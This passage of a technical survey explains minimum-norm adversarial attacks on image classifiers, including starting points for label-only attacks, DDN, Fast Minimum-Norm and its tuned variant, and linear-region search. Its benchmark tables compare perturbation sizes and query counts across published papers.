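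An attack this short can also supply examples for adversarial training. On MNIST, the average perturbation needed to fool a network, as measured by BP with 100 iterations, was 1.37 before adversarial training, 2.27 after training on DDN's examples, and 2.73 after training on BP's. On CIFAR-10, training on either attack's examples gave almost identical results.

### How much the starting point matters

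Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack ten times on one image, starting from different noise each time. The runs ended at two different minima, which were about equally far from the original image. In this case, the starting point determined where the attack ended but hardly affected the size of the perturbation. One image is weak evidence, and the test does not show how many queries a better starting point would have saved.

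Diehl, Brunner and Knoll measured the saving in *Copy and Paste* (2019) for targeted label-only attacks, which usually start from a whole photograph of the target class. Most of the photograph is background, which contributes little to the label but adds a lot to its distance from the original image. They cut out the part that matters and pasted it into the original image. They found that part with another network's saliency map, which marks the pixels with the most influence on the label, and smoothed the map so that the patch would work on other models too. They made 50 candidates with patches of random size and position, ranked them by distance to the original, and queried the model with each in turn until it returned the target label, which usually took no more than ten queries.

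They used the new starting points in a biased Boundary Attack, a faster version that samples promising directions more often, and ran it on 1,000 ImageNet images. An attack succeeded when its $\ell_2$ perturbation fell below 25.89. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded within each number of queries, including the queries used to find the starting point.

| Start | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 | Median queries to success |
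|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest image of the target class | 4% | 9% | 46% | 80% | 5,485 |
| Pasted patch | 29% | 38% | 75% | 90% | 1,541 |
| Pasted patch, attack retuned | 32% | 49% | 86% | 96% | 1,028 |

Diehl and colleagues cut the number of queries by 81%, from 5,485 to 1,028. The new start alone cut it by 72%, and the rest came from settings they changed to take advantage of it. The threshold, a perturbation of 25.89, is also loose. It corresponds to changing every value by 0.05, and some of the pasted images were below it before the attack took a step. The experiment shows that a good start gets an attack to a moderate perturbation much sooner, but it does not measure the effect on the smallest perturbation the attack can reach. Some of the starting images visibly contain both objects, such as a car and a dog, and Diehl and colleagues doubt that such an image should count as adversarial.

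A simpler method, used by the label-only attack *CGBA* (Reza, Rahmati and colleagues, 2023), is to try several photographs and keep the best. CGBA estimates the direction perpendicular to the boundary from the labels of randomly perturbed images, then searches along a semicircle whose ends are the original image and the current boundary point. If these ends are a distance $d$ apart, a point on the semicircle at an angle $\psi$ from the line between them, measured at the original image, is at distance $d\cos\psi$ from the original. Any new boundary point found there is therefore closer than the old one.

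For targeted attacks, Reza and colleagues took $K$ photographs of the target class, looked for the boundary in the direction of each, and started from the closest boundary point. With one photograph, the initial perturbation was about 85 and took about 20 queries to find. With 50, it was more than 30 lower and took only about 110 more queries. That is just over two queries per extra photograph, far fewer than a full binary search in each direction would need. From an ordinary start, CGBA-H, the version for targeted attacks, needed 1,000 queries to reach a median of 56 on ResNet-50, roughly what choosing among 50 photographs achieved in about 130. Both versions of the attack also converged faster from the better start. Reza and colleagues point out that other attacks could choose their starts the same way.

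Despite these results, most label-only attacks still begin with random noise, a random image or a perturbation that changes every pixel equally. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) criticise this in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* and propose a starting direction that can be computed without querying the model. Their method splits the image into blocks, measures how strongly each spatial frequency occurs in them, and generates a pattern from those statistics. Liu and colleagues report that the boundary is closer in this direction than in a random one, and that it matches the sign of the true gradient more closely.

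### Starts computed on a substitute model

An attacker without access to the target model's internals may still have another network trained for the same task. The attacker can run a fast gradient attack on this substitute model, and the resulting adversarial examples sometimes fool the target too. Those that don't may still be useful as starting points for another attack.

Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*. They ran PGD on a group of substitute models and tried the result on the target. If it failed, they used it as the starting point for a slower attack, either AutoZOOM or NES. Both estimate gradients from the target's scores, so the experiment does not cover label-only attacks, though Suya and colleagues expect those to benefit too. The attacks also kept perturbations within a fixed $\ell_\infty$ limit, so the experiment measured query counts and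 success rates, not perturbation size.

The next table gives the average number of queries per adversarial example in targeted attacks on ordinary networks. In each pair, the first number is for attacks that start at the original image and the second is for attacks that start from the substitutes. The last column leaves out the examples that fooled the target straight away.

| Dataset and attack | All successes | Without direct transfers |
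|---|---|---|
| MNIST, AutoZOOM | 1,610; 282 | 3,248; 770 |
| MNIST, NES | 3,284; 1,000 | 8,254; 3,376 |
| CIFAR-10, AutoZOOM | 1,203; 276 | 2,143; 781 |
| CIFAR-10, NES | 1,091; 340 | 1,632; 934 |
| ImageNet, AutoZOOM | 44,354; 30,089 | 45,166; 31,174 |
| ImageNet, NES | 18,797; 14,430 | 19,030; 14,939 |

Part of the reduction in queries comes from examples that fool the target immediately, as about 63% do on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but only 3.4% do on ImageNet. Failed examples also help, cutting queries by 21% to 76% (last column). They can be good starting points because these attacks do not need to start from a misclassified image, whereas the Boundary Attack would first have to push a failed example further until its label changed.

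The substitute has to resemble the target. Against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, examples from ordinary substitutes saved AutoZOOM only 3.8% of its queries and NES 0.7%. When Suya and colleagues used adversarially trained substitutes, the savings rose to 20.5% and 32.1%.

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) report the missing label-only test in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*. They ran four attacks on Inception-v4, an ImageNet network, once from each attack's usual start and once from a PGD example computed on a substitute network. Both versions of each attack use the substitute's gradients during the search, so only the start differs. Each cell gives the mean $\ell_2$ perturbation over 1,000 images, first with the usual start and then with the PGD start.

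| Attack | 1,000 queries | 2,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased Boundary Attack | 38.8; 26.3 | 28.4; 20.4 | 18.8; 14.4 | 14.2; 11.3 |
| SQBA | 26.1; 22.7 | 19.0; 16.9 | 11.2; 10.3 | 7.42; 7.02 |
| Prior-Sign-OPT | 82.0; 23.6 | 42.4; 15.3 | 12.8; 8.1 | 5.84; 4.86 |
| Prior-OPT | 49.3; 22.9 | 18.1; 12.2 | 5.7; 6.6 | 4.03; 4.55 |

The PGD start helps every attack at first. The biased Boundary Attack does about as well in 5,000 queries with it as in 10,000 without it. But the advantage shrinks with more queries, and for Prior-OPT it reverses between 3,000 and 4,000. Prior-OPT, Ma and colleagues' own attack and the strongest of the four, searches for the direction in which the boundary is closest. A PGD example from the substitute may lead it to a part of the boundary that is easy to reach but not the closest, in which case a good search does better from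 a neutral start. Against ViT, however, a network with a different architecture, Prior-OPT with ResNet-50 as the substitute was still slightly ahead with the PGD start after 10,000 queries (5.01 against 5.20).

Substitute models can also help after the attack has started. PARS-OPT, a label-only attack from *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025), uses several to improve its gradient estimates throughout the search.

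### A fast gradient start for Brendel-Bethge

An attacker with full access to the target needs no substitute and could run DeepFool or PGD on the target itself, then start Brendel-Bethge from the result. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* mentions this option but does not test it. The other experiments on starting points described above use different attacks, so none is a controlled test of how much this would improve Brendel-Bethge.

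A DeepFool start can save only a small number of queries, at least under $\ell_2$, because Brendel-Bethge converges quickly. It could easily take more computation than it saves. It would be worthwhile if it led to a closer part of the boundary than the nearest image of another class does. Testing this would require running Brendel-Bethge from both starts on the same images, with the same total number of passes, and comparing the final perturbations.

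## DDN and Fast Minimum-Norm: adjusting the allowed size during the search

Finding the smallest perturbation with PGD requires repeating the attack at many allowed sizes. DDN and FMN change the allowed size after every step, so a single run can replace those repeated attacks. Each iteration still takes one forward and one backward pass, as in PGD, and neither attack has a penalty weight to tune.

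### DDN step by step

Rony and colleagues developed DDN, short for Decoupled Direction and Norm, in 2018, two years before ALMA. They wanted an $\ell_2$ attack fast enough for adversarial training. DDN treats the direction of the perturbation and its length $\varepsilon$ separately. It starts at the original image with $\varepsilon = 1$, and each iteration has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, scale it to length $\alpha$ and add it to the perturbation.
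2. Multiply $\varepsilon$ by $1-\gamma$ if the model misclassified the image from the previous iteration, and by $1+\gamma$ if it did not.
3. Rescale the new perturbation to length $\varepsilon$.
4. Clip the pixels to the valid range and, if the result has to be a real image file, round them to 256 levels.

The attack returns the closest misclassified image it has visited. The step length $\alpha$ falls from 1 to 0.01 during the run, while $\gamma$ stays at 0.05.

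Carlini and Wagner rejected cross-entropy because its gradient varies too much for a single penalty weight to work. DDN can use cross-entropy because it doesn't have to balance the loss against the distance. It updates the allowed size based only on the predicted label, and it scales the gradient to a fixed length, which removes the variation in the gradient's size.

The value of $\gamma$ comes from how computers store images. The smallest possible change to an ordinary image file alters one value by 1/255. For a run to find such a change, $\varepsilon$ must be able to shrink from 1 to below 1.5/255, or about 0.006, and a hundred reductions of 5% bring it almost exactly to that value.

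In the linear example with a margin of 2 and a gradient of $(3, 4)$, the nearest boundary point is 0.4 away. The direction is right from the first step, so only the length has to change. It first grows to 1.05, because the model classifies the original image correctly, and then shrinks by 5% at a time to 0.417 at iteration 19. The next perturbation, at 0.396, no longer reaches the boundary. The length then alternately grows and shrinks. Since $1.05 \times 0.95 = 0.9975$, each pair of steps leaves it 0.25% shorter. After 51 iterations, the best perturbation has length 0.4007. Rony and colleagues point out that this slow drift makes the search finer over time. But DDN spends most of its first 20 iterations correcting a poor initial guess of the size.

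### DDN against Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool

The table shows untargeted attacks on 1,000 images from each dataset. Each cell gives the average $\ell_2$ perturbation over successful attacks, the number of gradients per image and, where available, the running time for all the images.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, 9 × 10,000 | 1.40; 54,007; 857 s | 0.154; 36,009; 1,793 s | 0.469; 21,309; 127,756 s |
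| Carlini-Wagner, 1 × 100 | 1.59; 100; 1.7 s | 0.173; 91; 4.6 s | 0.986; 48; 287 s |
| DeepFool | 1.97; 98 | 0.180; 25 | 0.380; 41 |
| DDN, 100 iterations | 1.46; 100; 1.5 s | 0.150; 100; 4.7 s | 0.383; 100; 594 s |
| DDN, 1,000 iterations | 1.42; 1,000; 14.9 s | 0.148; 1,000; 47.6 s | 0.362; 1,000; 5,934 s |

With 100 iterations, DDN's perturbations are 4% larger than those of the full Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST, 3% smaller on CIFAR-10 and 18% smaller on ImageNet, and DDN runs 215 to 570 times as fast. Increasing DDN's iterations to 1,000 shrinks its perturbations by only 2% to 6%. DDN also outperforms shorter Carlini-Wagner runs. Tuning does not explain this, because Rony and colleagues tuned those runs separately for each dataset but used the same DDN settings throughout.

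On ImageNet, DeepFool uses 41 gradients and finds a smaller median perturbation than DDN with 1,000 iterations (0.27 against 0.32). Its mean perturbation is slightly larger because it does badly on a minority of images. It also failed on 1.5% of the ImageNet images and a quarter of the MNIST images, while DDN with 1,000 iterations succeeded on all of them.

In targeted attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, DDN with 1,000 iterations came within 4% of the full Carlini-Wagner attack. The two attacks differed most clearly in short runs against the hardest wrong label. On MNIST, a single Carlini-Wagner run of 100 iterations reached that label for only 31.7% of images, while DDN reached it for every image.

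### Training on the closest adversarial example

A run of 100 iterations is short enough to use at every training step. In the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, the network learns from the worst example that PGD finds within a fixed distance. Rony and colleagues instead trained on the closest adversarial example, to push the decision boundary away from each image. They pulled any example beyond a set maximum distance back to that distance. They acknowledge that their method lacks the theoretical guarantees behind the worst-case method.

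They then attacked each network with Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and DDN and kept the smallest perturbation for each image. At an $\ell_2$ size of 1.5 on MNIST, robust accuracy was 40.8% with ordinary training, 67.3% for Mądry and colleagues' network and 87.2% with DDN training. At a size of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the figures were 0.1%, 56.1% and 67.6%. The comparison favours DDN training, because Mądry and colleagues had trained their networks against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations and the tests used $\ell_2$ ones.

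The same tests show that DDN missed closer adversarial examples on a good number of images, even with 1,000 iterations. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, its average perturbation was 1.84 and Carlini-Wagner's was 2.08, but the average of the smallest perturbation found for each image was 1.69.

### Fast Minimum-Norm line by line

In 2021, Pintor and colleagues built on DDN to make Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN), an attack that works under all four norms. FMN searches for the smallest $\varepsilon$ for which some perturbation of size at most $\varepsilon$ changes the model's decision. It starts with $\delta = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, and it stores the smallest successful perturbation so far as $\delta^\star$, whose size is initially set to infinity. Each of its $K$ iterations starts by computing the margin $m$ and its gradient $g$ at the current image.

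**Setting the allowed size.** If the model misclassifies the current image and $\delta$ is no larger than $\delta^\star$, FMN records it as the new $\delta^\star$. It then sets

$$\varepsilon_k = \begin{cases} \|\delta\|_p + m/\|g\|_q & \text{if } m \ge 0 \text{ and FMN has found no adversarial example yet,} \\[3pt] \varepsilon_{k-1}(1+\gamma_k) & \text{if } m \ge 0 \text{ and it has already found one,} \\[3pt] \min\left(\varepsilon_{k-1}(1-\gamma_k),\ \|\delta^\star\|_p\right) & \text{if } m < 0. \end{cases}$$

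The first case uses the formula for the distance to a linear boundary, with $\|\cdot\|_q$ as the dual norm. In the linear example it gives the correct size, 0.4, at once, whereas DDN needs about 20 iterations to get close. (On an exactly linear model, the image would land on the boundary itself, where the margin is zero and the label has not yet changed. DeepFool's extra 2% deals with the same problem.)

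If the image is classified correctly after FMN has already found an adversarial example, the allowed size is probably only slightly too small, so FMN increases it by a small percentage. After a success, it tries a smaller size. The third case takes a minimum because clipping the pixels can leave a perturbation smaller than the allowed size, and the search doesn't need to allow a size larger than the best known result. The minimum-norm version of APGD from Scionis and colleagues uses FMN's size updates.

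**Moving the image.** FMN takes a step of length $\alpha_k$ in the direction that lowers the margin fastest:

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta - \alpha_k \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}.$$

The step has a fixed $\ell_2$ length whichever norm the attack minimises. On a CIFAR-10 image, a step of length 1 spread evenly over the 3,072 values changes each by about 0.018, so a step length that suits $\ell_2$ can be far too short for $\ell_\infty$.

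**Projecting.** If the new perturbation exceeds the allowed size, FMN reduces it, by a different rule for each norm. Take the perturbation $(0.3, -0.4, 0.02)$:

| Norm | Allowed size | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_0$ | 1 | Keep the largest changes and undo the rest | $(0, -0.4, 0)$ |
| $\ell_1$ | 0.3 | Move every change towards zero by the same amount | $(0.1, -0.2, 0)$ |
| $\ell_2$ | 0.25 | Scale the whole perturbation down | $(0.15, -0.20, 0.01)$ |
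| $\ell_\infty$ | 0.25 | Cut every change to the limit | $(0.25, -0.25, 0.02)$ |

The $\ell_1$ rule shrinks the changes in the same way as PDPGD, except that FMN sets the amount of shrinking so that the total change equals the allowed size. Under $\ell_0$, the remaining changes can be as large as the pixel range permits, unless the user adds a separate cap per pixel.

Finally, FMN clips the image to the valid range, which, as with DeepFool, can leave it short of the boundary.

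**Reducing the step sizes.** Both $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ follow half a cosine wave from an initial to a final value. For $\gamma$,

$$\gamma_k = \gamma_K + \tfrac{1}{2}(\gamma_0 - \gamma_K)\left(1 + \cos\frac{k\pi}{K}\right).$$

In a 1,000-iteration run where the change in allowed size falls from 5% per iteration to near zero, the change is about 4.3% after 250 iterations, 2.5% after 500 and 0.12% after 900. The search can therefore move quickly at first and settle at the boundary as the changes shrink.

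### FMN on a curved boundary

The table shows these steps together on the parabola from the DeepFool example, where the margin is $4 - u^2 - v$, the original is at $(0.5, 0)$, and the nearest boundary point is 1.453 away. It follows FMN under $\ell_2$ with $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, since both values hardly change over the first few iterations of a long run.

| Iteration | Allowed size | Actual size | Margin afterwards |
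|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.652 | 1.000 | 1.836 |
| 2 | 1.703 | 1.703 | −0.615 |
| 3 | 1.617 | 1.617 | −0.510 |
| 4 | 1.537 | 1.537 | −0.280 |
| 5 | 1.460 | 1.460 | −0.010 |
| 6 | 1.387 | 1.387 | 0.261 |
| 7 | 1.456 | 1.456 | −0.009 |

The first estimate, 2.652, is the same overestimate that sends DeepFool far past the boundary. FMN's step is only 1 long, so the image stops well before that point, and the attack makes a new estimate, 1.703, where the gradient is a better guide. Each later step pushes the image outwards and the projection pulls it back, which turns the perturbation towards the nearest part of the boundary as it shrinks. After five iterations, FMN is within 0.5% of the minimum. FAB is still at 1.75 after three iterations, and DDN first crosses the boundary at its eighth iteration, at a distance of 1.48.

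FMN can still end in a local optimum. Pintor and colleagues describe the search as moving back and forth across the boundary while following it towards a point where the gradients of the margin and the norm point in opposite directions. The local minimum on the other arm of the parabola also meets that condition.

### What FMN changed from DDN

Pintor and colleagues list five differences:

- FMN shortens a perturbation only if it exceeds the allowed size, whereas DDN always rescales it to exactly that size. They consider this the main difference, because constant rescaling makes it hard to explore nearby points under other norms, especially sparse ones. Under $\ell_0$ it cannot work at all, since multiplying a perturbation by a constant doesn't change how many values differ.
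- FMN uses the margin as its loss instead of cross-entropy, which gives weaker gradients when the network is very confident.
- FMN estimates the initial allowed size, so the user doesn't have to supply one.
- The percentage by which the allowed size changes falls during the run. DDN keeps it constant, so its perturbation still changes length by 5% per step at the end.
- FMN can start from an adversarial example.

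### Starting from an adversarial example

FMN's optional starting point can be any input in another class or, for a targeted attack, in the target class. It could be a photograph, or the result of a faster attack. FMN first runs a ten-step binary search for the smallest $\varepsilon$ at which

$$x + \Pi_\varepsilon(x_{\text{init}} - x)$$

is still misclassified. Here $\Pi_\varepsilon$ is the projection for the chosen norm, so the path back towards the original depends on the norm. Under $\ell_2$ it is a straight line. Under $\ell_0$, the search restores pixels to their original values, starting with those that differ least. The search takes about ten queries.

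FMN then already has an adversarial example when the main loop begins, so it skips the linear estimate and uses only the percentage updates. This can be slow if the starting point is poor. At 5% per iteration, the allowed size takes about 14 iterations to halve and more than 30 to fall to a fifth of its initial value. On the parabola, the linear estimate came within 20% of the minimum in only two iterations.

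Pintor and colleagues say that starting from an adversarial point can greatly speed up convergence, but they report no separate test of this. Their results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 combine runs from the original image with runs from an adversarial point, and the curves in their appendix do not separate the two either. In their ImageNet comparison with PGD, FMN always started from the original image.

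Other results suggest that the possible saving is sometimes small. On the robust CIFAR-10 network used to compare convergence under $\ell_2$, FMN came within 10% of its final result in 28 queries, so even a perfect starting point could have saved only a few dozen of the 1,000 queries allowed. A good starting point helps more on networks where FMN converges slowly or where the gradients at the original image are misleading. In the second case, the starting point guarantees that the attack returns some adversarial example, and it may lead the attack to a different and closer part of the boundary.

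### How FMN compared with earlier attacks

Pintor and colleagues tested FMN on 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, using four MNIST networks and three CIFAR-10 networks. The MNIST networks included an undefended one and one that Rony and colleagues had trained on DDN's examples. Each attack was allowed 1,000 queries, counted as forward passes. They chose the best settings for each image separately, which shows what an attack can achieve when tuning is no obstacle. They also chose one setting for a whole dataset, which is closer to how people use attacks in practice.

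On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the median $\ell_2$ perturbations were:

| Attack | Median $\ell_2$ perturbation |
|---|---|
| FMN | 0.61 |
| Brendel-Bethge | 0.63 |
| DDN | 0.64 |
| FAB | 0.66 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.67 |

FMN's median is 3% smaller than Brendel-Bethge's, 5% smaller than DDN's and 9% smaller than Carlini-Wagner's. The gains are modest, and Pintor and colleagues describe FMN as comparable to the best existing attacks under $\ell_2$. The FMN figure combines two kinds of starting point, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the new updates.

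FMN had a larger advantage under the other three norms, where Pintor and colleagues report that it found smaller perturbations, converged faster and ran in less time than earlier attacks. Under $\ell_2$, FAB still took about twice as long as FMN to converge in the timing test described earlier.

Pintor and colleagues claim that FMN matched or beat other attacks on average in almost all of their tests. It was weakest in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which robustness benchmarks use most, so later work by some of the same researchers concentrated on that norm.

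### Tuning FMN for each network

Scionis and colleagues point out that even two configurations of the same attack can return different distances for the same image. Floris, Mura and colleagues (2023) measured how much this matters for FMN in *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization*. They used a program to choose the loss, optimiser and step-size schedule for nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, using 100 images for the search.

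The loss had by far the largest effect. With Adam and a schedule that cuts the step size when progress stalls, the average estimate of robust accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ size of 8/255 was 64% with the margin as the loss and 96% with cross-entropy. AutoAttack's average was also 64%, so using cross-entropy greatly overestimated the networks' robustness at that size.

Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024), in *HO-FMN*, rebuilt the attack so that users can exchange its parts. They made three changes to the algorithm itself:

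- They replaced the $\ell_2$-normalised step with one that suits the norm. For $\ell_\infty$, this is the sign of the gradient, as in PGD, so every pixel value moves by the same amount.
- They removed the linear estimate of the allowed size, because it would need an extra backward pass with other losses. In preliminary tests, the estimate had saved queries early in the run but had hardly changed the final result.
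- They allowed any differentiable loss, together with standard optimisers and schedules from deep-learning libraries.

They tried three losses: the margin, cross-entropy, and DLR, which divides the margin by a gap between the network's scores, much as ALMA does. They optimized each loss with plain gradient descent under two schedules, with Adam, and with AdaMax, a variant of Adam, for a total of 12 configurations.

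HO-FMN uses Bayesian optimisation to choose each configuration's numerical settings, such as the step size and momentum. It first runs FMN with eight combinations of settings and records the median perturbation for each. It then fits a statistical model that predicts the median for untried combinations and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. In the next 24 trials, it tests combinations that look promising or whose predictions are still uncertain, and updates the model after each trial.

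DLR with gradient descent and a cosine schedule was among the best three configurations on all nine CIFAR-10 networks and came first on six. This configuration is close to the original FMN with a different loss. But on the three networks where the margin loss and DLR both reached the top three with this optimiser and schedule, their medians differed by less than 1%. Cross-entropy also reached the top three on two networks, despite its very poor results the year before. Much of the improvement therefore probably comes from the new step and the tuned settings, though Mura and colleagues did not test the changes separately. The default FMN they compared against used a step of $\ell_2$ length 1, which averages at most 0.018 per pixel value. The tuned step sizes for gradient descent with the cosine schedule ranged from 0.03 to 0.30 per value.

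The next table gives estimates of robust accuracy on 1,000 images that the search had not used. The $\ell_\infty$ size is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The APGD column shows the better of two runs with different losses. "First choice" is the configuration with the smallest median during tuning, and "best of three" is the lowest estimate from the top three.

| Network | Default FMN | APGD | Tuned FMN, first choice | Tuned FMN, best of three |
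|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16, diffusion data | 74.4% | 71.8% | 72.4% | 71.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10, diffusion data | 71.6% | 68.7% | 68.8% | 68.3% |
| WideResNet-70-16, generated data | 70.4% | 68.4% | 68.3% | 67.8% |
| WideResNet-106-16, augmented data | 68.0% | 66.1% | 66.1% | 65.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10, generated data | 67.9% | 65.6% | 65.2% | 65.2% |
| WideResNet-70-16, modified robust loss | 66.4% | 63.1% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
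| ResNet-152, proxy data | 67.2% | 64.7% | 63.8% | 63.8% |
| WideResNet-28-10, modified robust loss | 63.9% | 61.6% | 61.8% | 61.8% |
| ResNet-18, generated data | 63.5% | 61.0% | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 61.9% | 60.8% | 59.7% | not given |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | 61.9% | 60.5% | 60.0% | not given |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L with ConvStem | 61.4% | 59.4% | 58.8% | not given |

Default FMN did worse than APGD on all 12 networks, by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points. Tuning lowered FMN's estimates by 1.9 to 3.9 points, even with only the first-choice configuration. Mura and colleagues say that tuned FMN beats APGD on all but two of the CIFAR-10 networks, but they count the best of three configurations on the test images. The first choice alone wins on four, loses on four and ties on one, and several of the differences are only one or two images in 1,000. These results suggest that tuning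 brought FMN level with APGD on CIFAR-10 at this perturbation size. Tuned FMN was slightly ahead on all three ImageNet networks.

FMN also produces the whole robustness curve in a single run, while APGD has to search over perturbation sizes to get it. On a batch of 128 images with the ResNet-18 network, tuned FMN took about 5 seconds and reached a median perturbation of 0.053. APGD with a five-step binary search took 18 to 20 seconds and reached 0.054. The search locates each distance only to within 1/255, or about 0.004, so the two medians are effectively equal and FMN's advantage here is its speed.

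These times exclude tuning, which took about 263 seconds for one configuration and has to be repeated for every new network. With roughly 14 seconds saved per batch, it would take about 2,400 images to make up the time spent tuning one configuration. Tuning all 12 would take nearly an hour, and making up that time would take almost 30,000 images, three times the size of CIFAR-10's test set. Someone who needs the curve of a single network would save time by tuning only gradient descent with the cosine schedule and DLR, which was never far from the best configuration on CIFAR-10.

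## Linear-region search started from a DeepFool example

DeepFool and FMN estimate where the decision boundary is by treating the network as linear around the current point. For a ReLU network, this linear description is exact up to some distance from the point and can be wrong beyond it. Linear-region attacks use the description only where it is exact. They take a region of the input space on which the network is linear, compute the smallest adversarial perturbation that ends in that region, and then try other regions.

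### The problem inside one region

For any image, each ReLU unit is either on or off, and a unit that is off returns zero. As long as no unit switches, the network's scores are linear functions of the pixels plus constants. The condition that a unit stays in its current state is a linear inequality, so a network with $N$ hidden units divides the input space into polytopes (bodies with flat faces) called linear regions, each described by $N$ inequalities.

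Let $Q(z)$ be the region that contains a point $z$. Inside it, the score of class $j$ is $V_j \cdot x' + a_j$. The smallest perturbation that takes $x$ into this region and gives it the wrong label $k$ solves

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad (V_k - V_y)\cdot(x+\delta) + a_k - a_y \ge 0, \quad x+\delta \in Q(z)\cap[0,1]^d.$$

This problem is convex, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. It is a quadratic program under $\ell_2$ and a linear program under $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$. Solving it for every wrong label and keeping the smallest perturbation gives the exact minimum for the region. Some regions have no solution because the decision boundary does not cross them.

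Solving the minimum-norm problem in every region would give the true minimum for the whole network, but there are usually far too many regions. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (2026) cites a result that, when the layers are wider than the input, the maximum number of regions grows exponentially with both the input dimension and the number of hidden layers. A straight line crosses far fewer regions. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) counted the regions along lines through MNIST images and found roughly as many as the network had units (96). But an attack can choose from thousands of directions, so it can still check only a tiny sample of the regions.

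### An example with two regions

Take two input values $u$ and $v$, an original image at $(0, 0)$, and a network with one ReLU unit that switches on when $u$ exceeds 0.3:

$$m(u,v) = 0.9 - v - 4\max(0,\ u - 0.3).$$

| Region | Margin in the region | Nearest boundary point | $\ell_2$ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u \le 0.3$, unit off | $0.9 - v$ | (0, 0.9) | 0.9 |
| $u \ge 0.3$, unit on | $2.1 - 4u - v$ | (0.494, 0.124) | 0.509 |

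At the original image, the gradient is $(0, -1)$, so it doesn't show that $u$ matters. DeepFool steps to $(0, 0.9)$, adds its 2% overshoot and stops. Other gradient attacks that start at the original image follow the same line. A line search back towards the original image doesn't help either.

A region search can draw random points around the DeepFool example. If it draws the direction uniformly and the distance uniformly between 0 and 0.9, about one point in five has $u > 0.3$. Solving the region of any one of these points gives the true minimum of 0.509, however far the point is from the original.

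### The 2018 algorithm

Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, turned this idea into an $\ell_2$ attack two years before they published FAB. It has five steps:

1. Run DeepFool, then use a binary search to move its example back to the boundary.
2. Solve the region that contains the original image, and keep the result if it is smaller than the DeepFool perturbation.
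3. Keep a pool of ten perturbations, which at first are all copies of the best one. Draw ten random points around each and solve their regions. A new perturbation replaces the largest in the pool if it is smaller and less than 1.5 times the size of the best. Do this five times.
4. Draw ten more points around the best example and solve their regions.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 twice, reducing the maximum sampling distance from the full size of the best perturbation to a half and then a third.

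This comes to at most 1,531 regions per image. The pool keeps the search from settling too early in one part of the boundary.

Croce and Hein found that moving from each solution to a neighbouring region doesn't work, because the solution usually lies where many faces of the polytope meet. The number of neighbours at such a point grows roughly exponentially with the number of faces, and all of them may be worse. Random sampling avoids having to choose among these neighbours and favours large regions, which cover more of the input space per problem solved.

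The attack draws the sampling distance uniformly because points sampled uniformly from a ball would almost never be near its center. In the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image, 99.96% of a ball's volume lies in the outer 1% of its radius.

### Sixteen clear wins out of 18

Croce and Hein first tested the attack on two small MNIST networks, for which an exact solver could compute the true minimum. Their attack found the minimum for all 50 images on both networks. Carlini-Wagner's perturbations were on average 3% and 7% larger than the minimum, and up to 45% larger on single images. DeepFool's were 12% and 14% larger on average. The region search took about 2 seconds per image on one network and under half a second on the other, while their own implementation of the exact solver took more than 1,000 seconds.

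The main tests used 18 larger networks with one, five or ten hidden layers of 1,024 units. The networks were trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or a set of German traffic signs, using either ordinary or adversarial training. Each cell below gives the average ratio of the size of Carlini-Wagner's perturbation to that of the region search, followed by the share of images on which the region search found the smaller perturbation. A ratio above 1 favours the region search.

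| Dataset and training | 1 hidden layer | 5 hidden layers | 10 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 1.029; 94% | 1.021; 89% | 0.989; 48% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 1.066; 83% | 1.013; 75% | 0.997; 68% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 1.064; 91% | 1.034; 80% | 1.023; 77% |
| Traffic signs, adversarial | 1.065; 95% | 1.036; 80% | 1.016; 68% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 1.090; 98% | 1.082; 96% | 1.073; 86% |
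| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 1.080; 100% | 1.065; 94% | 1.079; 86% |

Croce and Hein report improvements of up to 9% in 17 of the 18 experiments. The average ratio is clearly above 1 in 16 of them. In the seventeenth, on the adversarially trained MNIST network with ten hidden layers, the ratio is 0.997. They count it as an improvement because the region search found an adversarial example for every image, whereas Carlini-Wagner failed on 12.2% of the images, and the average excludes those failures.

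The results varied widely between images. Carlini-Wagner's perturbation was five times as large as the region search's on one image and only 27% as large on another. The region search also found the smaller perturbation on a smaller share of images as the networks got deeper. Deeper networks can have many more regions, but the attack checked no more of them. For networks with five or ten hidden layers, it also searched only for examples with the starting example's wrong label, so if another class needed a smaller perturbation than the one DeepFool reached, the search was unlikely to find it.

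One experiment separates what the start contributed from what the search added. On the adversarially trained MNIST network with one hidden layer, Carlini-Wagner beat the region search by more than 5% on 79 images. For these images, the average ratio was:

| Stage | Carlini-Wagner's size divided by this attack's |
|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.50 |
| DeepFool and binary search | 0.51 |
| First region search | 0.87 |
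| Second region search | 0.91 |
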